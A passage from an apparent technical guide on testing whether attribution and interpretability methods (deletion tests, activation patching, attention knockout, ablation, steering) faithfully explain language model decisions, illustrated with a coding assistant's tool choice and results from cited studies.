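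Scrambling can also leave much of the model's behaviour intact. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier with skip connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged. Its scores for the 1,000 possible classes still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar. Transformers also have skip connections, in the form of the residual stream, so the same caution applies to language models.

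On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did badly on the scrambling test. But they did better than gradients, input × gradient and integrated gradients at finding the regions whose blurring most affected the output. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend scrambling only as a pass-or-fail check.

Binder and colleagues report from earlier studies that the outcome can also depend on the model and the task. One of these studies, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found in its image tests that every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to scrambled weights. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs, one that uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise and one that avoids the biased similarity scores.

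For a language model, the owner should scramble the weights in every layer and compare the signed attribution scores from before and after. This could expose an attribution method's bias towards certain token positions. Attention rollout, for example, favours the earliest tokens in a model with a causal mask, and would probably still do so if the weights were random.

### Deleting the highest-scoring parts

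A map that changes with the model can still rank the parts of the input wrongly. In a deletion test, the investigator removes the parts one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and records the probability of the original output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the parts in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly if the ranking is good.

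Suppose five sentences, A to E, affect whether the assistant chooses delete_folder. One map ranks them from A to E and another ranks them from E to A. The probability of choosing delete_folder might change as follows:

| Sentences removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing A first | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Removing E first | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

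The usual summary is the area under the curve, with the share of sentences removed on the horizontal axis. For the map that ranks A first, this is

$$0.2\left(\frac{0.90}{2} + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15 + \frac{0.10}{2}\right) = 0.35$$

The other map has an area of 0.67, which is worse. Read from right to left, the bottom row is also the insertion curve for the map that ranks A first, because adding A, then B and so on produces the same inputs as removing E, then D, but in reverse order. That map's insertion area is therefore 0.67, and for insertion a larger area is better.

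Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use a single cut-off instead of a whole curve. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability drops without the top-ranked parts. For sentences A and B, that is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Sufficiency is how far it drops when only those parts remain, here 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. A good map has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, though some researchers rescale sufficiency so that higher is better.

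Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree when the input repeats itself. In the earlier example of two documents that each state the answer, the probability was 0.9 with either or both of them. A map that marks only one document as important has a perfect sufficiency drop of 0, because that document is enough by itself, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, because the model can use the other document. A map that marks both has a comprehensiveness of 0.8, so it helps to compute both measures.

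Negative scores need a separate check. If the warning has a negative score, a deletion test will remove it last, when almost nothing else is left. The owner should instead delete only the warning and see whether delete_folder becomes more likely.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* shows how much the choice of test matters. The researchers removed or added 5% of the tokens at a time on three classification tasks and recorded how often the answer differed from the original. A good map should produce many changed answers in the deletion test and few in the insertion test. The areas for Llama-3.1-8B were:

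| Method | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 0.276 | 0.152 |
| Input × gradient | 0.265 | 0.144 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.153 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.213 |

Of these methods, value zeroing did best on deletion and input × gradient did best on insertion. Integrated gradients beat random scores clearly on insertion but only narrowly on deletion, and did worse than random on the long IMDb film reviews (0.169 compared with 0.177).

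Some attribution methods also resemble the test used to evaluate them. Value zeroing and leave-one-out both measure the effect of removing a token or its content, so they should do well in a test that removes tokens, especially one that tracks probabilities. A high score for either is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same score for a method that works differently.

### Keeping the same number of words

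Some researchers use soft perturbation to avoid cutting a text down in large steps. They treat each word's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that word, and replace the embeddings of the other words with zeros. Soft-NS and Soft-NC are two such measures, for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0, D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

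Each *D* is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after a change to the input. For *D*<sub>0</sub>, the change is zeroing every word. For *D*<sub>keep</sub>, high-scoring words are the most likely to be kept, and for *D*<sub>remove</sub> they are the most likely to be removed. Higher is better for both measures.

The problem is that a map with higher scores keeps more words. In a text of 100 words, a map with an average score of 0.4 keeps about 40 words and a map with an average of 0.1 keeps about 10, even if they rank the words identically. In the "Controlled Retained Information" study, which tested Llama on IMDb reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, integrated gradients 18 and value zeroing 8. Random scores then got a higher Soft-NS (0.132) than integrated gradients (0.089) or value zeroing (0.032).

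The study corrects for this by raising every score *s*<sub>i</sub> to the same power *α*, chosen so that all maps keep the same expected share *π* of the *m* words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01 average 0.36. With *α* = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5, and the words keep the same ranking. The researchers repeated the calculation for 19 values of *π* from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws for each, and computed the area under the resulting curve.

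After the correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral. Over five datasets, they averaged 0.427 on one model, where the other methods ranged from 0.459 to 0.505, and 0.365 on the other, where the range was 0.419 to 0.467. The comprehensiveness results were less reassuring, because on one of the models random scores averaged 0.779, higher than both attention weights (0.768) and value zeroing (0.766).

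The researchers' own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention scores, did best on comprehensiveness, averaging 0.919 on that model and 0.520 on the other. The first figure depends heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the methods scored between 1.56 and 2.40, far above their scores on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, slightly behind value zeroing and attention weights at 0.57. The comparison also favours Grad-ELLM because the researchers set its number of layers to whatever worked best for each model and dataset.

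The correction makes comparisons fairer but doesn't improve the maps. On single sentences from film reviews, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when roughly half to two thirds of the words remained. The researchers don't know whether the model needed that much context or whether the maps ranked the most important words in the wrong order.

### Deletions unlike the training data

Even with the number of words equalised, the altered text is still unusual, and a model may change its answer for that reason alone.

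Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, include this problem in their definition of faithfulness. They call an attribution method faithful, for a given model and set of interventions, if it meets two conditions. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of each intervention within a stated tolerance *ξ*:

$$|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$$

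where Δ*ℓ* is the measured change in the output's logit and Δ̂*ℓ* is the change predicted from the scores alone. Validity means that the model's training covered the kind of altered input that the intervention creates.

Suppose a map predicts that removing the warning will raise the logit of delete_folder by 2.0, and the measured rise is 1.7. With a tolerance of 0.5, the prediction matches the measurement. But if the owner removed the warning by replacing its embeddings with zeros, the test may not be valid, because an ordinary language model is never trained on zero embeddings.

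Madsen and colleagues designed Steerling-8B to make one such intervention valid. It is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in tokens hidden behind a special mask token. Every token in a block of training text has the same chance of being hidden, and that chance is set at random between 0 and 1 for each block, so the model is trained on many inputs with missing tokens. Madsen and colleagues compute input attributions using integrated gradients, with the mask token's embedding as the baseline instead of zeros.

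Making a model interpretable in this way doesn't seem to make it much less capable. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. But its design also includes a layer of human-readable concepts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

Training with masks makes it valid to replace a word with a mask, but it doesn't guarantee that the attribution map agrees with the model's behavior. Someone still has to mask words and check whether the output changes as the map predicts. It's less clear that integrated gradients meets the validity condition. Madsen and colleagues describe the path from the mask to the word as one that the model was trained on, but masking during training produces only the two ends, not the embeddings in between, which belong to neither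 a mask nor a real word.

Most large language models learn to predict the next token and have no trained signal for missing text, so it helps to choose changes to the input that could occur naturally. A coding assistant has probably seen many projects both with and without a warning about deleting folders, so removing the whole warning is a more natural test than removing a fifth of the words at random.

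### Comparing the map with random selections

Another way to allow for strange inputs is to make the same kind of change to randomly chosen words. If deletion itself disturbs the model, it should affect the random selections too. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, use this comparison to test whether the 20% of tokens that a map ranks highest matter more than a random 20%. They calculate how much of the prediction remains when the model sees only the chosen tokens:

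$$\text{share retained} = \frac{s(\text{chosen tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

where *s* is the model's confidence in its original answer. In their example, a model has 78% confidence that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is positive. Its confidence is 72% with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 50% with no words at all. The two words therefore retain (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79 of the prediction. Basu and Chakraborty repeat the calculation for 50 random selections of the same size. If the map's words do better than 46 of them, the map has a win rate of 92%.

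A win rate of 92% on one text is fairly weak evidence. The study's formula gives a p-value of (1 + 4) / (50 + 1) = 0.098, so a random selection would do this well almost one time in ten. The study's results are more informative because they average over up to 500 texts per dataset.

The study covers seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights, averaged over all heads and layers, and gradients. They removed the remaining words in two ways. One was ordinary deletion. The other, retrieval infill, replaces those words with text from other examples and avoids words that would give away the answer. The choice sometimes reversed the conclusion, as these win rates for attention weights show:

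| Model | Task | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Inference between sentences | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | Inference between sentences | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Such large gaps were unusual. The median across 21 combinations of models and short-text tasks was 1.7 percentage points. But an investigator who used only deletion could not have known that the first result was so fragile. Infill is also imperfect, because the borrowed words may push the model towards a different answer. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence.

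Results also depend on how many tokens the test keeps and how the prompt is worded. On German text with GPT-2, gradients scored higher than attention weights, 54.5% to 47.2%, when the test kept 10% of the tokens. When it kept half, attention weights scored higher, 66.6% to 42.0%. With GPT-2 on short English reviews, changing the wording of the prompt cut the win rate of attention weights from 72.7% to 43.4%.

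The map's win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 English set-ups that used deletion. Basu and Chakraborty call these maps anti-faithful, meaning worse than random, which seems too strong for most of them. Only two had win rates below 40%, and because ties count as losses, a map no better than chance could score slightly under 50%. Still, it's worrying that so many maps had no clear advantage over random words. Fourteen of the 18 were gradient maps, which often did badly because they gave the highest scores to unimportant words at the start of a sentence.

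The study also compared faithfulness with human judgement, using e-SNLI, a dataset in which people marked the words that justify a conclusion about two sentences. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, Basu and Chakraborty measured how much a map's top tokens overlapped with the marked words. The correlation between this overlap and the win rate was smaller than 0.04 for every model, so a map that highlighted the words a person would choose was no more likely to be faithful. This was only one task, but the result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that human labels shouldn't be part of a test of faithfulness.

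### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even if a method does well in these tests, its scores may not help an investigator answer the question they care about. The theorem that Arora and colleagues cite, from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), is about this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues considered someone who wants to know how changing one input would change a model's output, such as a loan applicant asking whether a higher credit score would raise their predicted chance of approval.

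The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values. The only linearity it requires is that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

The first main assumption is that the input can vary continuously around its real value, and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the person cares about. The second is that the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and follow a different set of straight lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks easily meet this second condition.

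A model with a single input *x* is enough to see why the assumptions cause trouble. Suppose the baseline is 0, the real value is 1, and the person cares about values from 0.9 to 1.1. Since there is only one input, completeness forces its score to equal the whole change in output, *f*(1) − *f*(0). Consider two models:

- Model A is *f*(*x*) = *x*, so it rises from 0 to 1 and keeps rising.
- Model B rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1.1 at *x* = 0.9, then falls to 1 at *x* = 1 and 0.9 at *x* = 1.1.

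Both models get a score of 1, but a small increase in *x* from its real value would raise Model A's output and lower Model B's. The applicant therefore can't tell from the score whether to increase or decrease *x*.

The general proof uses the same trick. For any behaviour near the real input and any score, there is a model that has both, because one can bend its output elsewhere until the score comes out right. Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether a model is rising or falling. Let specificity be the worst-case chance of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity the worst-case chance of recognising a falling one. The theorem states that

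$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

This is a worst-case result, so real models could be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted how the output would change. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on the images.

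The theorem may not apply to text when each document is treated as either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to inputs with more than a few possible values, but here each input has only two. Shapley values can still mislead in this case, as the earlier example with two documents showed.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit for inputs that carry overlapping information. If equally good models can rely on different inputs, no ranking of those inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. One version of an assistant might rely on a warning in the project's instructions, and a retrained version might rely on a copy of that warning in another file. A faithful ranking would have to change between versions, so it wouldn't be stable. This is a reason to test again after every update, though it doesn't prevent anyone from explaining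 one fixed model.

Reliable answers are still possible in several cases. Complete and linear methods work when the model itself is linear. Gradients correctly show whether the output is sensitive to an input if the change is small enough. It's also possible to change the input and run the model repeatedly, whatever the model looks like inside. If *ε* is the smallest effect that matters, *δ* is the size of the change in the input and *L* is the steepest slope the model can have, the chance of detecting an effect on a single input with *n* runs is at least

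$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With *ε* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% would take about 20,000 runs.

The coding assistant's owner can avoid most of that work by testing only what happens without the warning, instead of every possible edit. An attribution map helps the owner choose which few segments to test this way, even if its scores aren't reliable enough to replace the test.

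## Testing a reading by changing the model's internal states

Running the coding assistant again without the warning shows whether its choice depended on the warning, but not how the warning's content influenced it. With an open-weight model, an investigator can change the activations while the model runs. The investigator can then trace information from one position and layer to another, and so test a claim like "the answer came from this sentence" inside the model.

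### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a chemist gives a model a report on a new compound, one that the model can't know about from training. The report says that the compound boils at 78 °C, and the model answers "78". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that would go like this:

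1. Write an altered prompt that differs only in the fact of interest. Here, the report says 87 °C instead of 78 °C.
2. Run the model on the original (clean) prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the altered prompt. It should now answer "87".
4. Run the altered prompt again, but replace the residual stream vector at one position in one layer with the saved vector from the clean run.
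5. Measure how far the output moves back towards "78", then repeat for other positions and layers.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "78" minus the logit of "87" (assuming each figure is a single token). Say the two logits are 15 and 11 in the clean run and 11 and 15 in the altered run. The difference is then 4 in the clean run and −4 in the altered run. If a patch brings it up to 3.6, the share of the effect that the patch restores is

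$$\frac{3.6 - (-4)}{4 - (-4)} = 0.95$$

A few patches might give these results:

| Patched vector | Logit difference | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the figure, layer 5 | 3.6 | 95% |
| Position of the figure, layer 20 | −3.2 | 10% |
| Final position, layer 5 | −4.0 | 0% |
| Final position, layer 20 | 2.4 | 80% |

In layer 5, the information is still at the figure's position. By layer 20, most of it has moved to the final position, so the investigator can look in the layers between for the heads that moved it.

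Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities because a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But a patch that only damages the model can also look successful. If it made the two logits equal, the difference would be 0 and the formula would give 50% restored, even though the model no longer favoured either figure. It therefore helps to examine each logit separately.

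Patching can only trace what differs between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" helps locate where a model handles the landmark, while replacing it with an Italian translation helps locate where the model represents the language. The chemist's two prompts wouldn't reveal the heads that detect that the question is about boiling points, because those heads do the same thing in both runs.

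### Necessary and sufficient information

Copying clean activations into the altered run, called denoising, tests whether they are sufficient to restore the original answer. Copying altered activations into the clean run, called noising, tests whether the clean ones were necessary. The two tests can give opposite results for the same pair of vectors, A and B:

| How the model uses A and B | Restore one in the altered run | Corrupt one in the clean run |
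|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | The answer returns | The answer survives |
| It needs both | The answer does not return | The answer breaks |

Noising can therefore miss duplicated information, just as leave-one-out does, while denoising can miss information that works only in combination. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, treats an unchanged output after denoising as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere. That conclusion is wrong when the model needs both vectors.

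Sufficiency is also weak evidence of where information came from. A vector in a late layer may restore the answer because it already combines what earlier layers computed. In the extreme case, patching the final position after the last layer fully restores the clean output, whichever sentence the answer came from.

To test the claim about the chemist's sentence, the investigator should therefore patch the sentence's own positions in an early layer, in both directions. If corrupting them changes the answer to "87" and restoring them brings back "78", the figure in that sentence was necessary and sufficient for the difference between these two runs. It wasn't sufficient for the answer itself, which also depended on the question and everything else the prompts share.

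### Blocking attention between chosen tokens

Patching at different positions suggests that information moved, and blocking attention tests a particular route. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, call this attention knockout. To stop position *r* from attending to an earlier position *c* in layer *ℓ*, they change the mask in every head *h* of that layer:

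$$M_{rc}^{(\ell,h)} = -\infty$$

Blocking a token sets its attention weight to exactly zero, as the causal mask does, and the softmax redistributes that weight among the other tokens. If a head gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three tokens, blocking the first changes the others to 0.75 and 0.25. The output may change because the head lost one token's information or because it now copies more from the others. Value zeroing avoids this ambiguity by leaving the weights unchanged.

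Geva and colleagues tested about 1,200 factual prompts on each of two models, GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28. In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, the subject is "Beats Music" and the answer is "Apple". They blocked the final position from attending to either the subject or the other words, several layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. This suggests that the final position first receives information about the relation, such as ownership, and then retrieves the answer from the subject.

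They blocked nine neighbouring layers at once in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J because information can get around a single blocked layer by moving between tokens in an earlier one. It can also travel through a token in between, for example if the coding assistant restated the warning before its tool call. Blocking attention from every later token to the warning in every layer closes all these routes, but this is close to deleting the text and no longer shows which route mattered.

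The important layers also differ between models. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues measured the share of words most strongly suggested by the vector at the subject's last token that were related to the subject. Switching off the early feed-forward layers at that token reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers to recalling facts at that position. An investigator shouldn't assume that a route found in one model exists in another.

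### What the three kinds of ablation assume

Ablation overwrites an activation to remove its contribution. It doesn't need a matched prompt, but the investigator still has to choose a replacement value.

| Ablation | Replacement | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Zero means "no information" to later layers |
| Mean | The average over many inputs | The average is neutral for this input |
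| Resampled | The value from another input | The other input differs in the relevant way and in few others |

Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend replacing activations with those from a matched prompt rather than using zero or mean ablation. Zero has no special meaning for most activations, and an unusual value can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the question being tested.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacements on a single scale. They used pairs of statements that differ in one fact, so that one is true and the other false. If a neuron's activation is *a* on one statement and *a*′ on its partner, then replacing it with *v* gives a dose of

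$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Anything below −1 overshoots. Take two pairs from a dataset in which the neuron's average activation is 4:

| Activation on true statement | Activation on false statement | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation |
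|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.6 | −24 | −4 |

For the first pair, mean ablation removes the signal exactly, while zero ablation pushes the neuron further towards "false" than a false statement would. For the second pair, even mean ablation overshoots by a lot, because the two normal values are so close together. Applying the same ablation to every prompt would therefore, in effect, test something different on each one.

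### Which sentences a chain of thought depends on

These methods can also trace a model's answer back through its written reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that most affected what came later. They used DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences.

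Their first method was resampling. They had the model continue 100 times from just after a sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that in the second case it wrote a new sentence in its place. They kept only replacements with a different meaning and compared the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{KL}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\,\|\,p(A)\,\bigr]$$

Here *S* is the original sentence, *T* is its replacement, and *A* and *A*′ are the answers that follow *S* and *T*. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more on average than calculations. An older method, which stops the model and makes it answer immediately, rated calculations highest. That method can miss the sentence that led the model to do the calculation.

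In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Its reasoning initially led towards the wrong answer, 20. In sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal, and the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately at that point didn't reveal the importance of this decision because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

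For the second method, Bogdan and colleagues used attention weights to identify "receiver heads", which concentrate attention from later text on a few earlier sentences. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. For the third method, they blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's token predictions changed in each later sentence.

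The methods agreed only weakly. The rank correlation with resampling was 0.22 for receiver-head attention and 0.20 for attention blocking, though the latter rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because resampling is noisy and the methods measure different things. Resampling includes a sentence's indirect effects through later text, while blocking attention aims to isolate direct ones. The correlation between blocking and resampling was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions, so the agreement probably isn't due to chance. Still, with correlations this low, a sentence's rank under one method is a poor predictor of its rank under another.

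Bogdan and colleagues also warn that a sentence's position affects its receiver-head scores and that blocking attention gives the model unusual inputs. For a single incident, resampling is the easiest of the three methods to interpret because the model produces ordinary text throughout. It needs no access to activations, but someone has to restart the model partway through its raw reasoning, which providers of closed models generally don't return.

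### When other heads compensate

Removing a component can lead researchers to greatly underestimate its importance. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the second layer made up for about 70% of the lost effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that compensation also occurs on ordinary training text when researchers remove single attention heads, though it is imperfect and noisy.

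The best-studied case is GPT-2 small completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads help write "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three lowers the logit difference between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57. The drop is small because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss, so it doesn't show that the three heads are unimportant. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

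Gong and colleagues find backups by removing each head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main heads. A backup should matter much more the second time. In this task, their method ranked a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they replaced the main heads in the first step with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. So the method seems to detect backups for the main heads rather than general damage to the model.

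It's less clear that backups are idle until something fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many are "counterweights", which push against a signal all the time. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the correct answer's logit and a later neuron subtracts half of what the first adds, so together they add 2. Removing the first neuron lowers the logit by only 2 instead of 4, because the later neuron has nothing left to subtract. The smaller drop looks like a repair, although no backup has switched on.

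In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later components responded roughly in proportion to the dose within its normal range, whereas a switch would have produced a jump. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights. *Copy Suppression* (2023) provides similar evidence from GPT-2 small, attributing 39% of the compensation in the name task to two heads that normally work against the correct name. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one main task, and three of the ten GPT-2 heads their intervention could reach didn't follow the pattern, so some backups may work differently.

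If removing one head changes little, the model may still have used it. Removing groups of heads together, or restoring the head's original output in an altered run, is a better test.

### Directions that can control an output without having caused it

Researchers often want to patch something smaller than a whole vector, such as a single direction that might represent one fact. If *v* is a direction of length 1, patching from run A into run B changes only the part of B's activation along *v*:

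$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can produce exactly the expected output through a pathway that the model wasn't using. Their smallest example is a network with one input *x* and three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals *x*, and the information travels through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

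Patching from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1, along a direction that mixes the first two units equally, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the difference in the first unit to activate the second and leaves the third unchanged, yet the result makes the patched direction look like the place where the network stores *x*.

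Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in one feed-forward layer to control which of two names the model preferred. Patching the direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, although patching the entire layer slightly increased it. After they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the patch reduced the difference by only 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, with a reduction of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after.

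*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) notes that other researchers dispute the idea of a dormant pathway, but it gives a more general reason to distrust a direction that has more effect than the whole vector. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction moves the answer by 3 units and the whole vector moves it by 1, the remaining directions must move it back by 2. A larger effect therefore doesn't mean the direction represents the concept more cleanly.

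Much of the excess comes from how researchers choose the direction. A common method trains it to make the desired answer as likely as possible. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way moved the model's judgement of film reviews three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the real effect, most of the excess disappeared. As a reference, they recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole vector at the same place.

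The same caution applies to steering, which adds a vector to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction. If an investigator pushes a "danger" direction in the coding assistant to ten times its normal range and the assistant stops deleting the folder, the direction can control the deletion, but it may have played no part in the original decision. Ahmad and colleagues found that one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B went from opposing the correct answer to supporting it as they moved the main neurons away from their normal values. An investigator who tested that neuron only after a strong push would wrongly conclude that it normally supports the correct answer. It's safer to stay within the range of values that occur on ordinary inputs and to compare the result with random pushes of the same size.

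### When a corrected tool choice counts as a repair

In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) audited interventions on a model's decision to call a tool, ask for more information, answer directly or decline. Their system reads an activation to predict whether the model is about to make a particular kind of mistake. If it predicts one, it runs the input again and adds a vector meant to correct that mistake.

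In Phi-3.5-mini, the intervention increased the number of correct decisions by 55. The total hides quite a lot of damage:

| Decision before | Decision after | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 107 |
| Wrong | A different mistake | 46 |
| Wrong | The same mistake | 47 |
| Correct | Still correct | 41 |
| Correct | Wrong | 52 |

The intervention corrected 107 decisions and broke 52, a net gain of 55, but those 52 were more than half of the 93 correct decisions it touched. The same change can help in one case and hurt in another. Asking for more information is better than calling a search tool when a customer hasn't said where a flight should leave from, but it is a mistake when the request already includes everything needed.

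Li and Li therefore require more than a net gain. When an intervention changes a wrong decision, the new one should usually be right. It should also leave correct decisions unchanged, with enough data to rule out chance in both cases, and do better than random vectors of the same size. In Mistral-7B, the chosen vector gained 12 correct decisions, while random ones gained 29 on average, so the gain evidently didn't come from the vector's direction.

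They fixed these criteria in advance for three further models. In all three, the chosen vector beat all 59 random ones, but only Qwen3-8B passed the full test. When the intervention moved Qwen3-8B away from a mistake, the model reached the correct action 73% of the time (95% interval 60% to 85%). The figures for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B were 58% and 63%, but their intervals included the 50% threshold.

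Even Qwen3-8B's result is weak evidence about the risk to correct decisions. The intervention broke none of the 211 correct decisions, but it acted on only six of them. Li and Li calculate that the true rate of damage among decisions it acts on could be as high as 39%. Their approval therefore applies to the rate of damage across all correct decisions, including those the intervention leaves alone.

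A successful repair shows that adding a vector was enough to produce the right action, but the model may have gone wrong for a reason other than lacking that vector. To support the explanation that it lacked the vector, the investigator could check whether the activation along this direction was unusually low in the failed runs, then lower it to the same level in successful runs and see whether the mistake appears.

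## Finding out why an attention head attends to a token

Patching can show that a head carried the warning's content to the position where the coding assistant chose its tool, but not why the head attended to the warning. Some heads might respond to prohibitions, and others to any sentence that names the folder. The attention weight could be 0.6 in both cases, but a head that responds to the folder's name would attend just as strongly to a sentence that recommended deleting the folder.

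### What early attribution graphs left out

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model got from one prompt to one output. Its nodes are features, and its edges show how much each feature contributed to later ones. To find the features, researchers train a transcoder, a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers in which only a few units are active at a time.

Features at different positions can influence each other only through attention heads. In their first attribution graphs, Anthropic's researchers froze the attention patterns, meaning they recorded the attention weights and treated them as constants. This made every edge linear, so they could add up the influence passing through all the heads. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that graphs built this way didn't show which heads carried an edge or why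 those heads attended where they did.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The early graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. This edge shows that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to the first "Sally", but not why it attended to that word instead of another.

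### Splitting a score into pairs of features

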